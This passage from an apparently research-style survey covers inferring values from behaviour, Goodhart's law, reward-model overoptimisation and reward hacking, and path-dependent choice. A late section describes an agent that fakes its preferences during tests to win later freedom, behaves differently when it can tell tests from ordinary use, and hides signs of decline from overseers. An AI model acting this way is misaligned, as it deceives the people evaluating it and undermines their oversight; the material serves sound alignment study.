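Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent acts sensibly. Their observer knows a person's entire policy but neither the planner nor the reward behind it. Every reward function is compatible with the policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

Suppose an agent always takes the largest number on a menu. All of the following pairs produce this behaviour.

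| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| takes the best option | the number itself |
| takes the worst option | minus the number |
| takes the largest number, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| takes the best option | 1 for what the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| takes the worst option | −1 for what the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else |

The first pair is the natural interpretation. The second reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. In the fourth, for example, the agent perfectly maximises a reward for doing what it did. Anyone can construct these three from any policy without learning anything about the person.

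Observing the agent in new environments helped to identify its reward when the observer knew the planner. It doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because each planner-reward pair can be extended to cover whatever the agent does in the new environment.

All five pairs give the same forecast, but the choice between them matters to someone who wants to help. Suppose a beginner keeps losing at chess. According to the natural interpretation, he wants to win and plays badly, so a helper should suggest better moves. If instead he wants to make exactly the moves he makes, he has nothing to improve. If he wants to win but the helper infers the opposite reward, the helper will suggest moves that lose faster. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that a helper who can't rule out any reward has no safe policy, because every policy has some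 reward under which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

### Do simpler explanations favour the right pair?

The degenerate pairs look contrived, but they are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be, so the usual scientific preference for simple explanations gives little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so none of them is much more complex than the policy.

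For example, suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is a million bits long. If applying a planner to a reward takes 100 bits, every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits. If building a degenerate pair from the policy takes 200 bits, that pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits, so the natural pair can't be more than 300 bits shorter than the degenerate one. A pair with the opposite reward is also at most slightly longer than the natural pair, since a program for the natural pair needs only a small addition to reverse both the planner and the reward.

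This depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the natural pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which it takes little code to apply a planner, reverse a sign or build a degenerate pair. The requirement is fair because choosing a language with the right answer built in would amount to assuming that answer.

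A more serious gap is that "almost as simple" may not be close enough. A common way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit. If the natural pair were even 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one, it would be about a million times as probable before considering any evidence. The two-step argument allows a difference of this size. To show that simplicity favours the wrong pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the natural pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but they only conjecture that it is.

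The argument for the conjecture concerns how much information it takes to say which behaviour is a mistake. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes the size of these effects, but a natural pair must also specify how far each one departs from what the person really wants. People disagree about such matters. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about a well-known puzzle over choices between gambles, their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the classification depends on culture, personality and even the order of questions, a short program probably can't calculate it from the policy. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't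 prove it.

The case of the opposite reward is stronger because it doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing the signs barely changes the program's length, and we have no reason to expect the shorter version to match the person's real preferences. A small difference in length might make one sign much more probable, but this would reflect the conventions of the programming language.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the reward for doing what the agent did. A simple planner would be slow with this reward, because it has to work out the agent's behaviour again for every option it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer planner can recognise the reward and run the policy only once. Limiting only the reward's complexity would still allow the reward that is always 0, and limiting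 only the planner's would allow the perfect maximiser. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixed pair could still use one degenerate solution in some situations and another in the rest.

### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

In practice, observers assume a planner. The assumption will never be exactly right for people, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate work this out for the standard models, using two criteria. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

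Theorem 56 concerns the weaker standard. Suppose the observer assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses better actions more often. The inferred reward will have the right optimal policies if the real agent takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, however it divides its remaining choices. But if the agent's most frequent action in some situation is a mistake, the observer will conclude that the agent wants that action, as with the borrower who usually took the worse of two loans.

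The stronger standard leaves much less room for error. By Theorem 57, a Boltzmann-rational model meets it only if the real agent is also Boltzmann-rational, though perhaps with a different sharpness parameter. Suppose an agent values three options at 10, 9 and 0, but chooses the best 50% of the time, the second-best 30% and the worst 20%, regardless of how far apart the values are. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner with a sharpness of 1 infers values of about −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, the logarithms of these frequencies. The observer identifies the best option correctly, but wrongly infers that a coin toss between the best and the worst, at −1.15, is better than the second option. The agent actually values the coin toss at 5 and the second option at 9.

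Theorem 58 shows that if an observer assumes the agent always acts optimally, any error in that assumption will make the observer misread at least some rewards, even by the weaker standard.

An observer can also be wrong about the environment or the discount rate. Even an arbitrarily small error in either can lead the observer to infer a reward that is about half the maximum possible distance or more from the true one. This follows from the same changes to the reward, including potential shaping, that prevented rewards from transferring between environments.

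Small errors in measuring the policy can also greatly change the inferred preferences. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, a slight error could reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof of this sensitivity relies on agents that are almost indifferent between everything. Such agents are probably rare, and a helper who misjudged one would do it little harm.

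### Agents that change their minds

The standard models assume that a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each step of delay. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to *hyperbolic*, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines what an observer can infer from such agents.

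They give the example of a person considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out reversals like this.

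The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this conflict. A *resolute* agent keeps to the original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home and doesn't buy. All three have the same reward function. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would need another explanation for the naive agent's behaviour, perhaps that it likes owning memberships.

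Knowing exactly how the person discounts and plans removes this error but not all of the ambiguity. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 now, and a second version of the reward function adds 100 now and subtracts 200 at the next step, whatever the person does then. If the person gives the next step a weight of one half, the two changes cancel and the option is worth 1 to them under both versions. An exponential discounter with a rate of 0.9 would still value it at 1 under the first version, but at 1 + 100 − 180 = −79 under the second. A helper who used the 0.9 rate to make consistent decisions for the person therefore couldn't tell from the person's behaviour whether to take the option.

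Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with a fixed limit on the number of steps, unless the agent and the helper discount the first step of delay equally. When it does arise, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the agent but has different optimal policies for the helper. Their theorems cover noisy versions of all three kinds of agent.

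### Supplying the missing assumptions

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observing behaviour alone. An observer could state such assumptions explicitly. One example is that people usually get more of what they want than they would by choosing at random, which rules out planners that take the worst option. Another is that rewards depend only on results, such as money or health, which rules out a reward for simply doing what one did.

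Both assumptions are reasonable, but they have exceptions. An addict may do worse than chance in some situations, and someone who keeps a promise may care about the act itself. The observer has to decide where each assumption applies, and can't do so from behaviour alone. Still, the assumptions don't have to specify the whole planner. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and inferred them together with the person's preferences.

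A known bias can even make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes an agent that can pursue either of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the danger. An observer who knows about the optimism can identify that reward, while one who assumes rationality would conclude that the agent considers the reward worth the danger. Skalse and Abate report that, in the paper's experiments, wrong models of the agent could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors became smaller as the models improved.

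Observers could also try to learn the biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a *differentiable planner*, a model of planning whose parameters a computer can adjust gradually until the model reproduces the demonstrations. Learning the planner could give a better estimate of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the differentiable planner was an approximation, and using it in place of an exact planner reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine learning from data with what is known about human biases.

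This approach doesn't avoid normative assumptions either. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the method either learned the planner with supervision or started from a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Supervision requires the observer to already know the reward in some tasks, which in chess may mean assuming that the player wants to win. Starting from a noisily rational planner requires the person to be close enough to rational for the adjustment to reach the right planner. Better approximations could reduce the loss of accuracy that Shah and colleagues found, but the observer would still need one of these assumptions to rule out a planner and reward that are both reversed.

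## What happens when inferred values, or the outputs themselves, become a target?

An observer who infers what someone values usually then acts on that inference. A library recommends books, or a company trains a language model to write answers that score well on a model of people's preferences. Acting on the inference can make it less accurate. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

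Lucas argued that a pattern in people's behaviour can collapse when they adapt to the regulations they face, a point now known as the Lucas critique. Suppose shops hire more staff whenever their prices rise, because each shopkeeper takes a higher price as a sign that customers want her goods. A government that notices this might try to raise employment by letting all prices rise. Once shopkeepers learn that prices are rising everywhere, they no longer take a higher price as a sign of demand, and they stop hiring. The pattern depended on their expectations, which the policy changed. They still wanted to make a profit, so an economist who started from that wish and their new beliefs could have predicted the result.

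Observers try to infer someone's values to find what will stay the same when a policy changes. But they infer those values from a record made under the old policy, so the inferred values may be just another pattern that fails under the new one.

A designer may optimise the inferred values, using them as a proxy for the system's real ones. Optimisation can also act on the observed system, either because training selects outputs that look a certain way or because the system itself aims to produce them. The evidence is then affected before anyone infers values from it.

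### Four ways to lose the connection

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who wants states of the world with a high value of some goal G but can only measure a proxy M. The regulator allows only states where M is above a threshold. They distinguish four ways this can weaken the relation between M and G. When the proxy is a set of inferred values, G stands for what the person really values, assuming there is such a thing.

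The *regressional* mechanism needs nothing more than random error. Suppose a library estimates how much a reader will enjoy each book, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent error. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If a book has an estimate of 4, its true value v and its error 4 − v must add up to 4. The probability of each combination is proportional to

exp(−v²/2 − (4 − v)²/2) = exp(−4 − (v − 2)²),

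which is symmetric around v = 2. The book's expected value is therefore 2, half its score. A value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a value of 4 with no error.

The reader will usually enjoy the top-rated book less than the library predicted, but it is still the best choice, because every book's expected value is half its score. The top-rated book may not be the best choice if some estimates are more reliable than others. A book with a score of 3 and an error variance of only 0.25 has an expected value of 3/1.25 = 2.4, which is higher than the expected value of 2 for the book that scored 4. Inferred values tend to be least reliable for options unlike any in the record, so a designer who maximises the raw estimates will choose unfamiliar options too often.

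The *extremal* mechanism operates when the relation between proxy and goal differs for extreme options. An observer who has watched the peaked agent choose from menus up to 10 may infer that it values every number at face value. To help, the observer might then give it 100, which the agent values at 20 − 100 = −80. The values that fit the record agree on numbers up to 10, but maximising the inferred one leads to larger numbers, where they disagree. An observer with more power to optimise could do more harm, for example by giving the agent 1,000.

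In the *causal* mechanism, the regulator's intervention breaks the connection. Suppose a music service infers that a listener likes a song if she plays it to the end. The inference is sound because she skips songs she dislikes. If the service then removes the skip button to increase complete plays, their number rises but no longer depends on what she likes. An intervention can also weaken a proxy while doing some good. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in general exam skills, which affect their scores on two tests. The pupils may benefit, but one score becomes a poorer guide to the other.

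The *adversarial* mechanism involves other agents with their own goals. If the music service promotes songs that people play to the end, musicians gain by putting the best part last. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the library example, half of even a very high score came from the book's value. This depends on the error being normal, since normal variables almost never take very extreme values. A *heavy-tailed* error takes them more often, because its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose a book's value is still normal, but its error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. The error then has a 1% chance of exceeding 10, while the value has a chance of less than one in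 a billion billion. Almost every book that scores above 10 therefore does so because of its error.

| Books that score above | Average value with normal error | Average value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average value of the options above it falls back to the average of all options, so optimising very hard is no better than not optimising. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the average value above the threshold instead grows without limit.

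Even with light tails, the proxy becomes less informative about the options that remain. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula gives a correlation of only about 0.14 between score and value among the books that score above 10, when both value and error are normal. They call this case benign because the library still gets very good books, even though it can hardly tell which of them are best.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors. Values in this example are never below 0, and the average value of options that score above a high threshold m is roughly proportional to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means that the error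 has a lighter tail. The average value therefore falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter, because an extreme error is then a stronger sign of a bad option. If the error depends on the value, a designer cannot predict what will happen from the weight of the tail alone.

These results matter for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models. A company first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. It then trains the language model to score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made an answer, averaged over the trained model's answers.

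Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail if scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the scores follow the 1/x² rule, so the original model's answers score above 1,000 about once in a million times. A new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original. Those answers score 2,000 on average, so the new model's average score is about 20 higher. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08, less than half the divergence from always keeping the higher-scoring of two answers. With even rarer and higher-scoring answers, the new model could achieve the same gain with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the high scores come from errors in the scoring, the answers may be no better than before.

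Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. On text written by a language model, the scores of one, Starling 7B, looked close to normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing that would make the trick worthwhile. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would have caused a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only a few hundredths. These results suggest that the errors have light tails too, but don't establish it. Kwa and colleagues also think that the errors of real reward models probably depend on the true value, whereas their reassuring theorems assume that the two are independent.

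### Why an accurate proxy can still mislead

Checking a proxy against data may not prevent these problems, because a proxy can be almost perfect on the data and still lead to a terrible policy, even when its errors are not especially large. *Regret* measures how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy, often as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

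Suppose a language model gives one harmful answer once in a million times. The reward model scores that answer 10 instead of −10, and scores every other answer correctly, between 0 and 9. Its average error on the model's answers is 0.00002, and a test with 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of missing the problem. But a policy that maximises the score will give the harmful answer every time, so its regret is 100%. The average error was low because the answer was rare, and optimisation made it common. Limiting the KL divergence to 1 would help, but the model could still give the harmful answer almost one time in ten.

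In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts regret, using a definition of regret adapted from Karwowski, Fluri and colleagues. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. More accurate proxies tended to give better policies, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several answers and about 0.61 with reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies with quite different regret.

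The choice of test comparisons also mattered, because accuracy best predicted regret when it was measured on the kinds of answer that optimisation would lead to. For reinforcement learning, that meant comparing very good answers with middling ones. Picking the best of several answers changes behaviour less, and there the best predictor was accuracy in comparing middling answers with poor ones.

### Proxies that nobody can game

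A stronger guarantee would be that increasing the proxy can never reduce the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot simply decides which rooms to clean. Any increase in this proxy adds at least 1 to the true reward, and leaving the kitchen dirty subtracts at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall.

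This guarantee fails if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing. Its average score is 0.5 under the true reward and 1/3 under the proxy that ignores the kitchen. If it always cleans just the kitchen, it scores 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The random policy is therefore worse under the true reward but better under the proxy.

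The same method works in general. If a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives every true reward and every proxy reward in between. Suppose a third policy has the same true reward as one mixture but the same proxy reward as a different mixture. Then, for any mixture between those two, one measure ranks it above the third policy and the other ranks it below. So when the robot can use every such mixture, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies as the true reward does, unless one of the two is constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that this also holds for policies that depend only on the current state, even if they must be nearly optimal according to the proxy. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a less trivial unhackable proxy.

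They acknowledge that this definition is very strict. It counts a disagreement between two policies even if no training process would find those policies, so a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if optimising it can give a lower true reward than the base policy does. Suppose the robot's base policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to clean each room, which earns 1.5 on average. The proxy that counts two rooms is not hackable, because optimising it earns at least 2. The proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot can maximise it by cleaning that one room, which earns 1.

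### How much optimisation the data can support

The best-known measurements of this problem are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people and trained proxies on its judgements. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

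R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and its training data. On this curve, the gold reward peaks at about 37% of the distance d at which the whole gain has disappeared.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't by itself avoid the problem. The researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, so this study also used a model in place of human judges.

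Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the greatest possible gain is roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}).

Here K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given request. The logarithm appears because the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the average when N is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the gain they support can't exceed the gain from picking the best relevant one.

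In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. The highest gain in gold reward closely followed √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, but M and √M fitted much worse. A designer who collects 500 times as many comparisons can therefore expect only a modest improvement. By their rule, the extra data would justify raising the limit on KL divergence by about 6. Their labels also came from a model, so the rule still needs testing with people.

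### When optimising a proxy does no harm

The essay *Constructing Goodhart* points out that it is hard to build a simple example in which optimising a proxy is worse than doing nothing. If the error is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, maximising the proxy is still the best policy, as in the library example with normal errors. The essay argues that harm usually comes from trade-offs. Its example is the old story of a Soviet nail factory that had a target for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

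The number of nails is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to buy, because machines affect the value of the output only through the number of nails. The essay calls such a proxy a bottleneck. The number of nails is a bad proxy for choosing a mould, because the mould also affects their size. Optimising the number may still help at first. If the factory is making giant nails, smaller moulds improve both number and size. Once the factory has made every improvement that has no drawback, it can make more nails only by making them worse in some other way. That may still be worthwhile for a while if the factory started with too few nails, but eventually the losses will outweigh the gains.

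Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), turns this idea into a general argument against maximising any fixed proxy. He uses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible level. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them and rises with each of those. If optimisation converges to a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out must be at its lowest level. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes.

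Maximising only part of what someone values may or may not be harmful. Suppose happiness x and beauty y can't be negative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

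Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance* to separate such cases. It holds when some feature the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. The starting point (3, 3) meets the condition and (2, 2) does not. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relied on a different condition, which Neth rejects partly because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it.

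The argument applies to inferred values because choices reveal little about how much someone values a feature that was the same in every option. If a tenant has viewed only quiet flats, her choices show how she trades rent against space but not how much she minds noise. A program that searches the whole city for the best combination of rent and space may well find her a flat beside a motorway, because noisy flats are cheaper. If noise were unrelated to rent, the search would not favour noisy flats.

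Neth concludes that anyone who wants to maximise utility must choose between a utility function that includes everything that matters but is too complicated to write down, and one that is simple enough to use but leaves things out. He argues that being consistent doesn't solve this problem, since an agent can satisfy every axiom of rational choice while maximising the wrong thing.

 

Neth also considers changing the proxy as circumstances change, but choosing the right new proxy requires measuring the same features that were too hard to measure before. A more modest remedy is to stop optimising when things start to get worse. This requires much less information, but someone must still notice the decline and know that the optimisation caused it.

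His result covers only where optimisation ends up, so outcomes may improve for a long time before the harm begins. It also assumes that the optimiser can always trade the omitted features for the included ones. A designer who can't affect the omitted features, or who stops early, may do well with an imperfect proxy.

### When the outputs are the target

The pressure can also act before the inference, on the outputs from which the observer infers the values. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to have the intended values or some others. A system with the intended values always passes a certain test, and one with the other values passes 10% of the time. If the system passes at the first attempt, the probability that it has the intended values rises from 50% to 1/1.1, or about 91%.

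Suppose the developer adjusts the system after each failure and tries again, up to 20 times. In the worst case, the adjustments change how the system behaves on the test but not its values. A system with the wrong values then has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of eventually passing, so a pass raises the probability that the system has the intended values to only about 53%. This can happen even if the system knows nothing about the test, because the developer is selecting for versions that pass.

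Adjustments may also change the values for the better, which would give the developer a good reason for confidence apart from the pass itself. How much confidence is justified depends on whether the adjustments more easily change the system's values or only its outputs on the test. A test that played no part in the selection would provide better evidence, at least about the contexts it covers.

An agent that knows someone is observing it can also choose what to reveal. The menu {8, 15} normally distinguishes the peaked agent, which takes 8, from the unbounded agent, which takes 15. But suppose the peaked agent knows that it will be free to make its own choices later only if it takes 15 now. It values 15 at 5, which is 3 less than it values 8. If it expects to gain more than 3 from being free later, it will take 15, and the observer will learn nothing about which agent it is.

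The observer could make the agent give up more to keep up the pretence. If the agent expects to gain 30, it would lose 33 by pretending through eleven such tests, and it would do better to take 8 from the start. But the observer needs to know roughly how much the agent expects to gain, which depends on the values and beliefs that the test was meant to reveal.

Another approach is to keep the agent from knowing when it is being observed. Suppose it gains 3 by taking 8 instead of 15, but loses 30 if someone sees. It will take 15 whenever it thinks the chance of being seen is above 10%. If it can't tell tests from ordinary use, it will behave the same way in both, so the tests will predict its behaviour even though they don't reveal its values. If it can tell them apart, it can take 15 in every test and 8 the rest of the time. Current language models sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary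 use, so their behaviour in tests does not always reliably predict what they will do elsewhere.

An agent may also exploit errors in the observer's measure. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some other quantity X, and the agent favours options where its own goal multiplied by X is high. For example, if an examiner tends to overrate long answers, an agent could put the content it wants to spread into its longest answers and let the examiner select them. The examiner's scores would rise, along with the amount of that content in the selected answers.

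Neth's advice to stop when things get worse is harder to follow if the agent knows which signs of decline the designer is watching for. The agent can then keep those signs from appearing while the results deteriorate.

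## What if values depend on the order of events?

An agent's values may depend on what has already happened to it, although the arguments so far have mostly treated them as fixed while somebody observes the agent, tests it or optimises a proxy for what it wants. A result is path dependent if it varies with the order or history of events even when the end conditions are the same. For example, a tenant might choose a different flat from the same list if she viewed the flats in a different order. An observer usually sees only one of an agent's possible histories, and has to infer from it what the agent would have done after another.

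### Choosing in stages

People often deal with a long list by picking the best from each part of it and then comparing the winners. The economist Charles Plott (1973) studied choices for which this makes no difference. Let C(A) be what the agent chooses from a set A, which may be one option or a shortlist. Plott's condition, path independence, is that for any sets A and B

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

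The left side is the agent's choice from both sets at once, and the right side is its choice among the items it picked from each set. An agent that takes the largest number satisfies the condition. It takes 9 from {3, 7, 5, 9}, and it also ends up with 9 if it first takes 7 from {3, 7} and 9 from {5, 9}, then chooses between those two.

Suppose a tenant scores flats out of 10 and takes the first one that scores at least 6. If two flats score 7 and 9, she takes whichever she sees first. Her choices can violate Plott's condition when she sees the winners in a different order from the original list. An observer who saw her take the 7 might conclude that she prefers something about that flat. If the letting agent always showed flats in alphabetical order by address, her choices would satisfy the condition, and she would behave like someone who prefers acceptable flats whose addresses come early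 in the alphabet. The observer would have to change the order of the list to find out that she has no such preference.

A more careful tenant's choice can also depend on the order in which she sees the flats. Suppose she compares each new flat with her current favourite and switches if the new one is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Flat | Rent | Space | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash Road | best | worst | middle |
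| Birch Road | middle | best | worst |
| Cedar Road | worst | middle | best |

Suppose a renter compares flats two at a time and keeps whichever is better on at least two of rent, space and quiet. Ash beats Birch on rent and quiet, Birch beats Cedar on rent and space, and Cedar beats Ash on space and quiet. As a result, she always takes the flat she sees last. If she views them in alphabetical order, she keeps Ash over Birch and then gives it up for Cedar. These two choices fit a ranking of Cedar, Ash, Birch, but she would choose Birch over Cedar. A committee that votes on two proposals at a time can behave the same way, even if every member has a fixed ranking.

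Ryan (2014) notes in *Path independent choice and the ranking of opportunity sets* that path-independent choices don't always come from a ranking. Suppose a third tenant shortlists the cheapest flat and the quietest. One flat is cheap and noisy, one is expensive and quiet, and one is in between on both counts. She shortlists both flats from any pair, so a ranking would have to place all three equal, but when choosing from all three she leaves out the one in between. Her shortlists are still path independent. If a path-independent agent always chooses exactly one option from every finite set, its choices do follow a ranking.

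### Adding up what each good is worth

Order can also matter when an economist values a bundle by adding up what a consumer would pay for each small addition to it. If the payments all reflect one utility function, the total depends only on the starting and final bundles, just as the net height a walker gains doesn't depend on the route. The problem of *integrability* is to determine when marginal valuations could all come from one utility function.

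Suppose a consumer has x units of one good and y of another. At the margin, the first good is worth 1 + y to her in money, and the second is always worth 1. She starts with neither and acquires one unit of each, a little at a time. If she acquires all of the first good before the second, y stays at 0 while she does so, so the first good is worth 1 and the second adds another 1, for a total of 2. If she starts with the second good, it is worth 1, but y is then 1, so the first good is worth 2 and the total is 3.

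The two totals would be equal if the valuations were symmetric, meaning that a small increase in either good changed the marginal worth of the other by the same amount. Here, an extra unit of the second good raises the marginal worth of the first by 1, while an extra unit of the first has no effect on the marginal worth of the second. If the second good were worth 1 + x instead of 1, both changes would be 1, either order would give a total of 3, and the utility function x + y + xy would account for every payment.

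This is a real inconsistency only if money counts as a third good. If the consumer can only swap the two goods for each other, only the ratio of their worths affects what she does, and she will give up the second good for the first at a rate of 1 + y to 1. The utility function x + log(1 + y), with the natural logarithm, gives the same rate, so she swaps as someone with an ordinary ranking would. The totals of 2 and 3 differed because the unit of measurement was unsuitable. Dividing both marginal worths by 1 + y gives totals that don't depend on the order. With two goods and smoothly varying valuations, such a factor exists at least near any given bundle.

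If she can keep and spend money, the valuations are actual payments and the economist can't rescale them. Suppose she starts with 10 in cash and always pays exactly what each addition is worth to her, so that every trade leaves her as well off as before. She ends up with one unit of each good and either 8 or 7 in cash, depending on the order in which she buys them. In a single ranking, both results would have to be level with her starting point, and therefore with each other. But one result includes more cash, so no ranking in which more money is better can fit her valuations.

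*Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory* (Hurwicz and Richter, 1979) showed that symmetry is equivalent to a "no-cycle" condition, which is easier to interpret as behaviour. In this example, a trader could sell the consumer the second good for 0.9 and then the first for 1.9, and then buy back the second and then the first for 1.1 each. The consumer gains 0.1 from each trade by her valuation at the time, but she ends with no goods, as she started, and 0.6 less money.

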